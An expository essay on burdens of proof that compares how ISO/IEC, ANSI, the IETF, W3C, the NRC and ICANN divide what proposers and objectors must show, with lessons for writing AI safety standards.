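# Who must prove what in technical standards bodies, and what AI safety rules can borrow

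## What a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is a rule about who must support a claim with evidence and who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Courts have worked out such rules in the most detail, but any body that writes technical standards or safety regulations needs one too, although many have never written theirs down. If nobody can show whether a proposed limit for a chemical or test for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is sound, a committee must still decide what to do, and its decision determines who bore the burden. Who bears it matters most when a possible harm would be severe but nobody has yet observed it, as with several of the harms that AI safety rules aim to prevent.

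Even lawyers find the term "burden of proof" confusing. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about schooling for a disabled child, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that part of the confusion arose because the term had long covered two distinct duties.

### The parts of a burden

A dispute over a rented flat shows the parts of a burden of proof. A landlord wants to keep some of the tenant's deposit to pay for a burnt carpet, the tenant denies burning it, and an adjudicator decides.

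The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence for the decider to consider a claim at all. A claim that doesn't meet it fails before anyone weighs the evidence. In a tenancy decision from the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a landlord's claim for damage failed because the landlord presented no photographs, inventory or other evidence of the unit's condition at the start or end of the tenancy. The threshold is low. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) collects the phrases lawyers use for it, including "scintilla of evidence".

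The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. In a decision from the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, tenants said they had paid a deposit of $875, while the landlord said it was $550. The adjudicator found the two figures equally probable. Because the tenants bore the burden, they got back only $550.

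The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. The usual standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which the Deposit Protection Service, a British scheme, uses to rule on tenancy deposit disputes. According to its guide, *Common misunderstandings and misconceptions*, the adjudicator must find it more likely than not that the tenant broke the agreement and that the landlord suffered, or is likely to suffer, a loss.

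The *default* is what happens if nobody meets the burden. Under the British scheme, the tenant gets the money, because the deposit remains the tenant's until the landlord proves a claim to it, according to the Deposit Protection Service.

The scheme tells landlords that tenants have no obligation to prove their position, but that supporting evidence is vital for tenants too. Both are true because of what lawyers call the tactical burden. If the landlord produces dated photographs of the carpet, first unmarked and later burnt, a tenant who stays silent will probably lose, though no rule requires the tenant to respond. Prakken and Sartor point out that the tactical burden can pass back and forth any number of times during a case, while the burden of persuasion stays with the party the law assigns it to. People who say the burden "has shifted" often mean only the tactical burden.

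*Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (Walton, 2010) describes four standards of proof, each stricter than the last, as defined in a computer model of legal argument. A claim meets the scintilla standard if at least one argument supports it. It meets the preponderance standard if the evidence for it also outweighs the evidence against it. For clear and convincing evidence, the difference in weight must exceed a fixed threshold. Proof beyond reasonable doubt also requires the weight of the contrary arguments to be below a fixed ceiling, so a claim with a great deal of supporting evidence still fails if one serious counterargument remains.

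### Changing one part at a time

*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) describes a burden of proof as a triple: the people who bear it, the claim they must prove, and the standard they must meet. Each can change while the others stay fixed, and so can the default, which the triple leaves out.

*Schaffer* was close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion. Parents in Maryland challenged a school district's education plan for their son. The hearing judge thought the evidence was close, placed the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief, and remarked that very few cases end in a tie. Ties may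 well be rare in disputes with records and witnesses, but when nobody has observed the harm, the evidence on both sides is usually thin, and the burden of proof will decide the outcome far more often.

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court lowered the standard of proof but left the burden on the same party. The employer, a food distributor, had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, and the employer lost. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and sent the case back to be decided again under that standard. It defended the lower standard as one that lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". American courts require stronger proof when one kind of error is much more serious than the other, as when a state confines someone to a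 psychiatric hospital.

Criminal law can put the burden of production on one side and the burden of persuasion on the other. In a murder trial, Prakken and Sartor explain, the prosecution doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence. An accused person who pleads self-defence must bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that there was no self-defence. Under the same rule, the tenant in the carpet dispute would point to a line in the inventory that mentions a mark, and the landlord would then have to show that the mark was something else. In a *split burden* of this kind, an objector must first produce a credible concern, and the other side must then show that it is met. This is attractive for a standards committee because it screens out idle objections without requiring the objector to prove the whole case.

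The statutory default in *Schaffer* keeps a child in the current school placement during a dispute. The Court noted that Congress could have chosen the placement the parents wanted instead, and that choice would not have changed who bore the burden of persuasion. Similarly, a deposit scheme could leave the burden on the landlord but, if proof fails, divide the money or hold it for another month in case better evidence turns up.

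### Where the burden starts

The classic account is in Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric*, an early nineteenth-century textbook. Whately describes a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", a position that stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. It is not an estimate of probability, so the law can presume an accused person innocent without supposing that most accused people are. Whately gives existing institutions the same protection, because change is not good in itself and whoever demands it should justify it. The Supreme Court relied on much the same idea in *Schaffer*, quoting a treatise that assigns the burden to the party who wants to change the present state of affairs.

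Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish an existing restriction can reply that every restriction is an evil, so its defenders must prove it necessary. But both of Whately's presumptions count against a *new* restriction, so a person who proposes a safety rule has to overcome both.

A decider can sometimes reasonably treat a claim as true without evidence for it. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but it is still reasonable for him to handle it as if it were, because needless care is a minor inconvenience, while treating a loaded gun as unloaded could kill someone.

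Unequal access to evidence is another reason to depart from Whately's starting point. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the school held the relevant facts. The Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already gave parents the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation, in some cases at public expense. By the same reasoning, an objector who can see none of the other side's data has a stronger case than the Schaffers did for being relieved of the burden.

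### Standards bodies

A technical standards body is an organisation that writes shared specifications for products, processes or tests, usually through committees. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has 170 national standards bodies as members and has published more than 25,000 standards (ISO, 2025). Many committee members come from companies, and others are officials, academics and, less often, representatives of consumer groups. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no formal membership, so it has no way to determine who could vote (Nottingham, 2024, *Consensus in Internet Standards*). Like many standards bodies, it decides by consensus, which roughly means general agreement short of unanimity.

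Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard just because a body has published it, but contracts, government purchasing and law can give it force. If a buyer writes the standard into a contract, a supplier who departs from it is in breach. Governments buy on a large scale, and US policy encourages federal agencies to prefer consensus standards in their purchasing. Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute. European Union law gives certain listed standards a *presumption of conformity*, which means that a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. Trade law also influences states. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), the agreements that took effect with the World Trade Organization in the mid-1990s encouraged the use of international standards.

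Some scholars doubt that the legal concept of burden of proof applies outside court. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports the charge of "hasty transference" and answers it with an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. One person wants a friend to invest in a property and another advises against it. A friend who stays in doubt will not invest, so the person urging the investment bears the risk of failing to persuade, even though no judge or statute assigns it. Wigmore did see one radical difference: the law lays down in advance what each side must prove. A committee that has not done so can argue over a clause for months without agreeing on what would settle the matter.

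Walton's narrower doubt is that people who meet to decide what to do have no burden at the outset, because nobody has yet taken a position. He places the burden at the point when someone defends a proposal. Godden and Wells place it earlier. Someone who only suggests an option must, if challenged, show that the group *could* take it, and someone who recommends the option must show that the group *should*. In a standards body, the *proposer* is whoever asks the body to adopt a text, and is therefore recommending it. An *objector* asks the body not to adopt the text, or to change it.

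### The burden in the committee and the burden in the text

People often confuse the question of who must justify a text inside the committee with that of who, under the finished text, must show that a product is safe.

Walton's example of imported drug ingredients shows the difference between the two burdens. Contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, had killed patients in the United States. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe, and suggested that the importer should have to show that it was safe. The suggestion was about the burden written into the law. But the member was also asking Congress to change the law and so, on Whately's principle, had to justify the change.

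One can hold that importers should prove safety, that whoever wants such a rule should first make the case for it, or both. The demand that AI developers prove their systems safe is about the burden that a rule's text would place on them. It does not settle how much evidence the person proposing the rule must bring before a committee accepts it. A committee that insists on proof of harm at that stage may never adopt a rule that requires proof of safety.

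### Permissive and restrictive texts

The effect of the committee's burden depends on what the text would do. A *permissive text* makes an option available, while a *restrictive text* forbids something or sets conditions on it. The table below covers cases where the evidence is too weak for anyone to meet the burden.

| | Burden on the proposer | Burden on the objector |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissive text** | A manufacturer asks a food committee to allow a new sweetener. Nobody knows its long-term effects, so it stays off the approved list. | The sweetener goes on the list, because nobody can show that it does harm. |
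| **Restrictive text** | A government proposes a ban on emptying ships' bilges at sea. It has no data on the damage, so ships carry on. | The ban takes effect, because shipowners cannot show that the practice is harmless. |

The sweetener example is invented, but the bilge ban is a real case that Walton cites as an early use of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against serious harm before the science is conclusive. Officials gained the authority to prohibit the practice even though data on its effects were too scarce for a risk assessment.

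Requiring the proposer to prove their case is cautious when the proposal is a new product like the sweetener, because the public avoids an unknown risk while the evidence is missing. When the proposal is a safeguard like the bilge ban, the same rule leaves the sea unprotected in the meantime. A body that holds every proposer to the same burden is therefore much less cautious than it appears, because it is as strict with new safeguards as with new products.

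The table assumes that the sweetener is unavailable without approval and that ships may discharge without a ban. The first assumption often fails for voluntary standards. If a committee refuses a permissive text, companies may still sell the product without its endorsement, so the refusal protects people less than the upper left cell suggests. A permissive text can also protect people. Walton reports the criticism that officials were reluctant to allow folic acid in food because they feared it would mask vitamin B12 deficiency, although the additive reduces birth defects. In that case, caution about permitting the additive left the public less protected against birth defects.

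## What proposers and objectors must show in standards bodies

Standards bodies seldom use the phrase "burden of proof", but their procedures divide it between proposers and objectors. Four sets of rules show how. ISO shares one set with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. The others belong to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States; the IETF; and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology. W3C states most openly which side has to convince the other, and it explains why.

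### ISO and IEC

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country. Those that undertake to participate actively in a committee are its P-members.

A standard begins as a proposal for a new work item. The current Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) place the "onus" on the proposer to document it. The documents must make a substantial case for market relevance and give national bodies solid information to vote on. The proposer must also justify the need to standardise each aspect, list the relevant standards and regulations, describe how the standard would affect different groups, and supply at least an outline. An annex suggests further material, such as sales estimates, a cost-benefit analysis or expected benefits to society, but proposers need not follow it strictly.

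The proposer has to show that a standard is worth writing, but not yet that a particular limit or test is sound, because the draft may not exist. The proposer's burden is one of production, because the committee's chair and secretariat must make sure that the proposal contains enough information for a vote.

The proposer must meet the burden of persuasion in a ballot that normally lasts 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal. At least four of those who approve must also nominate experts to do the work, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 members. The project can't start without both, but a proposer who lacks only the experts can ask for a second ballot, lasting four weeks, to find them.

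A national body that votes no must attach a statement justifying its vote, or the vote does not count. Suppose all 20 P-members of a committee vote, 13 for and 7 against. The proposal has 65% support and fails. If one of the seven sends no statement, the count becomes 13 out of 19, or about 68%, and the proposal passes. This burden of production is very low, because the secretariat may not judge the quality of a statement and even one poor sentence keeps a negative vote in the count.

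Once the experts have a working draft, the committee circulates it, usually for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take account of all views.

Opposition counts as sustained only if someone has voiced it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interest concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the committee has otherwise agreed. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned. If one expert from a consumer group objects to a test method and nobody else from that side agrees, the leadership can note the objection in the minutes and proceed. If the leadership finds sustained opposition, it must hear the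 objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but it need not succeed.

Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote on the full draft. A draft that passes but still needs technical changes normally goes to a further six-week vote. To pass either vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A negative vote now counts only if it comes with technical comments. If it is unclear whether the comments are technical, the committee's secretary has two weeks to contact the national body, and any remaining disagreement goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees. A national body cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text, so one that wants an extra safety clause must either accept the draft without it or vote no and explain why.

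The objector's burden of production thus rises as the text matures, from any statement to a technical one. But nobody weighs the technical reasons before counting the votes, so the count takes the place of the standard of proof a court would apply. If slightly more than a quarter of the votes are negative and come with technical comments, the draft fails, even if the rest of the committee thinks the comments are weak.

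Delay also favours objectors. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 12 months, and a committee can sometimes issue a provisional type of document instead. If the project is a new safety requirement, a long enough deadlock leaves products without it.

A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. A participating member (P-member) can complain that a committee's action, or its failure to act, broke the rules or was not in the best interests of trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. It must fully document the complaint. If the appeal is about a proposal or draft, it must also raise a question of principle or show that the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, so an ordinary disagreement over a number is unlikely to qualify. The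 committee keeps working during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

### ANSI

ANSI oversees the organisations that write American National Standards but does not judge the technical content. What a proposer must show about a clause depends on which organisation writes the standard. That organisation must show ANSI that it followed the Essential Requirements, ANSI's rules for a fair process. ANSI (2026) kept the 2025 edition in force unchanged and told every accredited organisation to confirm its compliance by 9 March 2026 or risk its accreditation.

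Under the Essential Requirements, a developer must consider a negative vote only if it comes with comments related to the proposal. The developer must then try to resolve the objection and tell the voter in writing what it decided and why. If the voter is still dissatisfied, the developer must also tell them in writing that an appeals process exists.

The Essential Requirements also oblige every accredited developer to report unresolved objections to the members who vote on the standard, who can then reaffirm or change their votes. The Laser Institute of America (LIA), which develops the Z136 laser safety standards, does this through a further ballot. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* requires the drafting subcommittee to first address every objection and try in good faith to build consensus. Members who did not vote the first time can vote in the further ballot. If one voter thinks a proposed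 limit on eye exposure rests on too few measurements and the drafters disagree, the other voters will see the objection before the result is final, and the objector can still try to persuade them.

If that fails, the objector can appeal to the developer and then to ANSI, but only about procedure. The voter in the example could argue that the subcommittee never answered the point about measurements, but not that the limit is too high, however good the evidence. The restriction is understandable, because ANSI oversees developers in many unrelated fields and could hardly keep experts on all of them. But if a committee follows every step and still gets a safety limit wrong, nobody can correct it on appeal.

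### The IETF

In an often-quoted line from a 1992 talk, the internet engineer Dave Clark summed up how the IETF sees itself, saying that it rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code". The fullest explanation of rough consensus is RFC 7282, written by Pete Resnick, an engineer then at Qualcomm. It sets out principles without prescribing procedure, and Resnick admits that many of the IETF's practices do not live up to them.

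*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF wants running code, meaning working software, to count for more than theoretical designs. A proposer with a working implementation has gone a long way towards showing that a design is feasible. Running code is much weaker evidence about failures that are rare or appear only under attack, because software can run well for years before such a failure occurs.

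In Resnick's first example, a chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A for a data structure. Several people object for technical reasons. The chair tries format B, hears even more objections on different grounds, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. Instead of looking for agreement, the chair should have asked whether anyone could *not* live with format A, and why. People who merely prefer format B would then have nothing to add, and the group could examine any real faults. It may find a fault serious enough to change course, or convince the objector that the fault is tolerable. The better question gives objectors a burden of production, because they can no longer block a choice just by stating a preference.

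Sometimes the objector stays unconvinced. Resnick describes a group that has chosen protocol X, which one participant calls a hack compared with the more elegant protocol Y. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have much code similar to X and do not think an untested design is worth the risk. The chair can declare rough consensus because the group has addressed the objection, even without accommodating it. The chair must first be satisfied that the group considered the consequences of leaving the text unchanged and that the result still meets the technical requirements. The objector is also owed a reasoned explanation.

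Under this approach, the number of people on each side matters little. In another of Resnick's examples, a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network and has no mechanism for backing off when it does. Nobody answers them, and a hundred people then write in to say that the document is ready. The group still lacks even rough consensus, because a technical issue remains open. Conversely, an objector whose point the group has already answered might recruit a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to post messages of support. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, the five or so experts who favour the existing text can still have rough consensus.

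The group must answer an issue regardless of who raised it. It must still deal with a real fault if the person who pointed it out leaves, if the objectors give up from exhaustion, or if two of them trade silence on each other's proposals. At least on paper, none of the other three bodies protects a minority with a good argument so strongly. But the protection covers every kind of objection, including a company's technical objection to a new safeguard, which is then delayed until the group has an answer.

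At the IETF, the chair decides what counts as an answer to an objection. Anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal, as opponents of a draft on the encryption method ML-KEM have done. Unlike ANSI, the IETF always accepts a technical error as a ground for appeal.

### W3C

W3C's Process Document (W3C, 2023) requires adequate implementation experience before a specification can become a Recommendation, W3C's name for a finished standard. W3C's staff, known as the Team, ask whether each feature exists in working software, whether independent versions work together, whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one, and whether the public can use it. CADE Project's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation* reports that WebTransport, an interface that lets web applications exchange data with little delay, had to remain a Candidate Recommendation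 until at least 30 October 2026 while implementers demonstrated that their versions worked together.

A new edition of the W3C process took effect in August 2025. It removed one late phase but kept the qualifications for a Recommendation (W3C, 2025). PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reports that working groups had found the removed phase mostly administrative. The new edition also adjusted details of how W3C handles objections, so some of the time limits in the 2023 edition may have changed.

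Before a W3C draft can move to the next stage, the working group must give a public, reasoned response to every issue that anyone has raised about it. W3C defines consensus more strictly than ISO does, requiring that a substantial number of people support the decision and that nobody sustains an objection. But the chair may record a decision without consensus once the group has duly considered the dissenters' legitimate concerns, so a dissenter cannot block a decision just by telling the chair that they cannot live with it. W3C does advise groups to prefer a proposal that meets only weak objections over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose.

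Anyone, including people outside W3C's member organisations, can then file a Formal Objection, which starts what Nottingham calls a "somewhat onerous appeal process". The objector must summarise the issue and give reasons, and should cite technical arguments and suggest changes that would remove the objection. The suggestions can be vague. Under the 2023 edition, the Team has up to 90 days to look for agreement. If it finds none, the case goes to a W3C Council drawn from the Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group. The Council upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons.

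Meanwhile, the specification cannot advance. As with the school placement in *Schaffer*, what happens during the dispute is separate from who loses it. An objection must be convincing to defeat a text, but even a weak one can delay it for months. Some cases end sooner, as when a member objected in 2025 that the W3C Vision, a statement of the organisation's aims, had to support unified standards that work across organisations. W3C announced that the Council had unanimously overruled the objection, using a short procedure for cases where every potential Council member agrees with the Team's recommendation.

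W3C's guide to Formal Objections says that the burden of convincing lies on the objectors. Someone who writes only that a feature "is bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to find out whether that is true. The objector has to explain why and should provide evidence and references. The guide gives four reasons for not having the Council make the case itself. Looking for new arguments would slow the Council's decisions. More people would bring disputes to it, which would shift decisions from the working groups to the centre. If it helped one objector, it would have to help all of them, and it would have too much work.

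Under the guide, though, the Council should not dismiss an objection merely because nobody supplied "incontrovertible proof". If it sees potential merit in a claim, it can investigate, or ask the Team to, until its members know enough to decide responsibly. Anything it discovers may affect the decision, but "the responsibility to make a convincing objection remains on the objectors". Even if the Council overrules an objection, the working group may not simply ignore any parts that had merit.

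An individual objector must give an argument, but the members' representatives on W3C's Advisory Committee can challenge the Council's decision without giving any reasons. Under the 2023 edition, one representative starts the appeal, and if at least 5% support it within a week, the whole committee votes. If more members vote to reject the decision than to approve it, the decision is overturned.

### How the burden moves

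| | ISO and IEC | ANSI | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the proposer must show** | Market relevance, then two-thirds support | Depends on the developer; ANSI checks the process | Active support, ideally with running code | Implementation experience and support |
| **What an objector must bring** | A statement against a proposal; technical comments against a draft | Comments that relate to the proposal | A technical reason | Reasons, and a convincing case before the Council |
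| **What the group must do next** | Respond to comments and try to resolve sustained opposition | Try to resolve the objection and reply in writing | Consider the issue and explain any refusal to change the text | Reply publicly, with reasons |
| **If the objector is still unconvinced** | The text advances if it has the votes | The text advances if it has the votes | The text advances if the chair finds that the group has answered the issue | The chair can proceed, but a Formal Objection halts the text until W3C resolves it |
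| **What an appeal can be about** | Breach of rules, trade or public interests, with extra conditions for drafts | Procedure only | Technical error as well as procedure | Technical or procedural matters |

In all four bodies, the people who want a text bear the burden of proof first. Once they have won enough support, the draft occupies the ground, in Whately's phrase, and anyone who wants to stop it must give a reason. A relevant reason shifts the burden to the group, which must answer it. An objector who wants to go further after that must convince someone higher up.

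This looks like the split burden in a murder trial with a plea of self-defence, except that a jury is independent of the prosecutor. In a standards body, the first to judge whether the answer is good enough is usually the chair or leadership of the committee that wants to finish the text. Outsiders who review the decision later can correct for this. The IETF and W3C let them reconsider the technical question, while ANSI's rules let them consider only whether the committee followed the right steps.

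The proposer's opening burden also leaves out safety. Market relevance, support and working software are reasons to think that people will use a standard, but they aren't evidence that using it is safe. The rules do prompt some thought about harm, since ISO and IEC require a statement of how a standard will affect different groups, and W3C seeks wide review. But nobody has to show that a text is harmless before it can advance, and the group has to address a hazard only if a participant raises it.

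Someone who worries about a hazard therefore bears the burden of proof whether they object to a committee draft that permits a risky practice or propose a clause to restrict it.

### Do speed and workload justify W3C's rule?

All four of W3C's reasons concern the effort of making decisions, not which side is more likely to be right or how bad a mistake would be. This is reasonable for most web standards, because W3C can correct an awkward feature in a later edition or withdraw its endorsement of a whole Recommendation. A hasty decision therefore usually leads only to some rework.

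Whether vague objections are worth investigating depends on how much harm the possible error could do. Suppose that one vague objection in fifty points to a real defect and that the Council needs two weeks to investigate each objection. It would take the Council about two years to find one defect. That is too long for a defect that browser makers could repair in a month, but worthwhile for one that would expose the medical records of millions of people, because nobody can make those records private again.

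Whether to overrule objections quickly depends partly on what the text does. If it adds a new safeguard, every month of delay leaves people exposed, so there is a good case for handling objections quickly. If it makes a risky feature available, a delay protects people only if browser makers wait for the standard before releasing the feature.

The argument from consistency is the weakest of the four, because treating objectors alike means applying the same rule to all of them. A rule that the Council will investigate any credible claim of severe and irreversible harm would do that, while still leaving most objectors to make their own case. The main difficulty with this rule is that objectors would learn to describe every problem as severe, and the Council would have to decide which descriptions to believe.

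That would bring back the serious problems of workload and centralisation. A council that does research for anyone who asks will soon do little else, and working groups will have less reason to settle disputes themselves. W3C expects Formal Objections to be rare, but they may be rare partly because objectors have to do the work, so their rarity doesn't necessarily mean that W3C could investigate more of them.

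These arguments support a burden of production, but they help much less in deciding who should lose when the evidence is balanced. By then the Council has read the arguments and done whatever investigating it thought worthwhile, and ruling for the objector takes no more work than ruling against. Workload could justify W3C's choice only if giving objectors a better chance of winning would attract many more objections.

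A stronger argument for the choice appears elsewhere in the guide, where W3C asks the Council to give due weight to a working group's consensus decision. If thirty specialists examined a privacy risk and judged it acceptable, their judgement is evidence for the group's decision, even when the arguments before the Council seem evenly matched. This holds only if the specialists did examine the risk. When an objection raises a severe harm that the group never discussed, or dismissed in a sentence, the group's consensus is not evidence about that harm, and the objector should not have to overcome that consensus.

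W3C's rule also depends on objectors being able to get the evidence. On the web they often can, because specifications are public and a programmer who suspects a privacy leak can build a page that demonstrates it. An objector to a standard for testing unreleased AI models could not run the models, while some of the companies on the committee could. The W3C Council may request information from anyone, but W3C's process does not let it force a company to hand over test results. If a standards body adopted W3C's burden of proof without giving objectors easy access to evidence, it would be requiring proof that only their opponents have.

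## What counts as an evidence-based objection

How much evidence a committee can fairly demand from an objector depends on what the objector asserts. Suppose a draft standard would let hospitals use an AI system to read chest scans without a radiologist checking the results. The developer supports the draft with a trial in which the system read scans from 300 patients and made no serious mistakes. Five people object:

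- A radiologist produces a scan on which the system missed a tumour, which is a demonstrated defect.
- An engineer points out that the system learned from one manufacturer's scanners and could misread images from another's. This is a mechanism by which harm could occur, though nobody has seen it happen.
- A hospital manager reports that three earlier systems did well in similar trials and badly on the wards. This is a record of failure in similar cases.
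- A statistician thinks the trial was too small to reveal rare mistakes, which is a gap in the developer's own evidence.
- A patient believes that a person should make every diagnosis, however accurate the system is. This is a disagreement about values.

Committees that ask for "evidence-based" objections often mean only objections like the radiologist's. But the engineer can cite the training data, and the manager can cite the earlier results. The statistician can show by arithmetic alone that if the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 patients would find no such mistakes about 74% of the time. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Enough further testing could settle every objection except the patient's.

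### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasoning from incomplete evidence, called a reason to doubt an argument a *defeater*. Safety engineers have since borrowed the term. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, which may still be true.

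Pollock's usual example is someone who sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. If a reliable friend who has examined the object says that it is white, the friend's report rebuts the conclusion. If the observer instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, the discovery undercuts the conclusion. The object may still be red, but its apparent colour is no longer evidence either way, because a white object would also look red under that lamp.

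The radiologist's scan rebuts the claim that the AI system is safe. The statistician's arithmetic undercuts that claim, because it shows that the trial could easily have missed mistakes, not that the system makes any. The manager's record also mostly undercuts the claim, by showing that trials of this type have been poor guides. The engineer's mechanism can do either. It rebuts the claim if images from other scanners would probably confuse the system, since that is a reason to think the system unsafe. It undercuts the claim if the trial used only the familiar make of scanner, since the trial then could not have shown whether the problem is real. The patient's objection is not a defeater of the safety claim, because the patient may accept that the system is safe.

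An objector can therefore be right without proving harm, but whether that is enough to block a draft depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. If the developer must show that the system is safe, the statistician's objection blocks the draft until someone runs a larger trial, but it has no effect if the statistician must show that the system is unsafe. A committee that demands evidence of harm from every objector has put the burden of persuasion on objectors, perhaps without noticing.

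Undercutting objections are also easy to make, since every study leaves something out. The red lamp matters because it makes white things look red, while a lamp in the next room would be irrelevant. Similarly, an objector who points to a gap should give some reason to think that filling it could change the decision.

A nuclear regulator, the organisation that manages internet domain names, and an international food commission have each written down what an objector must supply. Their requirements differ greatly for an objector who argues that the proposer ran its tests only in conditions easier than those of real use.

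### Nuclear licences

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and nuclear waste storage sites. Anyone with a stake in an application can ask for a hearing, but must submit a "contention", a specific issue of law or fact to decide. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1), sets the test for contentions. *Nat'l Whistleblower Center v. Nuclear Reg. Comm'n* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists what a contention needs: an explanation of its basis, supporting facts or expert opinion, references, and enough information to show a genuine dispute. The issue must also be material to the licence, and the NRC grants a hearing only if at least one contention is admissible, as the court explained in *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024).

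These are burdens of production. Under NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant has the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. Together, the two regulations split the burden. *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) makes the split explicit for cases about expanding spent-fuel storage at reactors. Whoever requests the hearing must show that NRC should hold one, while the applicant bears the "ultimate burden of proof (risk of non-persuasion)". Half a century ago, Grandey complained in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof* (1974) that almost a century of American administrative law had produced no settled way to divide the burden between applicants and the members of the public who oppose them.

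Suppose a company applies to build a reactor whose backup pumps must keep the core cool after a pipe breaks. It tested the pumps in clean water, but after a real break the water could carry shreds of insulation. An objector who writes only that the tests were inadequate will fail, as will someone who tells W3C only that a feature "is bad for privacy". To get a hearing, the objector need only identify the passage in the application, explain why it matters to the licence, and supply a fact or an expert's opinion that debris can affect such pumps. The objector doesn't have to show that the pumps would fail, because the company must show at the hearing that they would work.

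In practice, the first stage can be hard to pass. When the company Holtec applied to store spent nuclear fuel in Lea County, New Mexico, several environmental groups and a company called Fasken submitted many contentions. NRC's licensing board, which hears such disputes, found them inadmissible and denied the petitions, and in *Beyond Nuclear* the court rejected the challengers' case. Holtec therefore never had to meet its burden of persuasion in a hearing against these objectors. It still had to satisfy NRC's staff, who review every application whether or not anyone objects.

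NRC rewrote its hearing procedure in 2026. In its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), it planned to "refine but not raise" the test for contentions. Objectors would have to name the legal requirement at stake and state whether the application omits something or covers it inadequately. Applicants would have to answer contentions with evidence at the outset instead of at a later hearing, although the presiding officer would still decide whether to admit a contention before weighing that evidence. NRC announced the final rule on 30 October. The agency aims to complete most contested cases in about a year, and hearings will no longer wait for the staff to finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Starting earlier saves months,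 but objectors may have to argue before they can read the staff's conclusions.

### New internet domains

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) decides who may run new top-level domains, which are web address endings such as ".org". It published the guidebook for its 2026 application round in December 2025 and has since made only minor revisions, according to CADE's *ICANN updates 2026 Round Applicant Guidebook with minor revisions*.

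ICANN's *Module 4 Community Input, Objections, and Appeals* limits objections to four grounds: the proposed name is confusingly similar to another, infringes someone's legal rights, is contrary to norms of morality and public order recognised in international law, or faces substantial opposition from a community it targets. An independent panel first has 30 days to dismiss objections that are manifestly unfounded or abusive, including those with insufficient evidence. For the rest, ICANN's *Appendix 3 Materials Related to Objections and Appeals* puts the burden of proof on the objector throughout.

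Only the community ground requires likely detriment. The objector must prove that the community is clearly delineated, that its opposition is substantial, that the name is strongly associated with it, and that the application is likely to cause "material detriment" to the rights or interests of a large part of it. If the objector fails to prove any one of these, the objection fails. When the panel judges detriment, it can consider how certain the harm is. On the ground of confusing similarity, the objector must show that confusion is "probable, not merely possible".

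Suppose a company applies for ".asthma" and promises to keep out sellers of fake medicine. It has tested its checks only in one country, where a public register makes real pharmacies easy to identify. A long-established patients' association objects that the checks may not work elsewhere. This gap is relevant because the panel may consider weak protection for users. But if the association cannot show that harm to patients is likely, it loses, even if the panel agrees that nobody knows whether the checks work. The association would also struggle to find out more, because only the panel can initiate document requests.

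The association would do better to submit the same point as a public comment. If the comment could affect an evaluation, ICANN's evaluators must ask the applicant about it. A commenter has no burden of persuasion but can't force a ruling.

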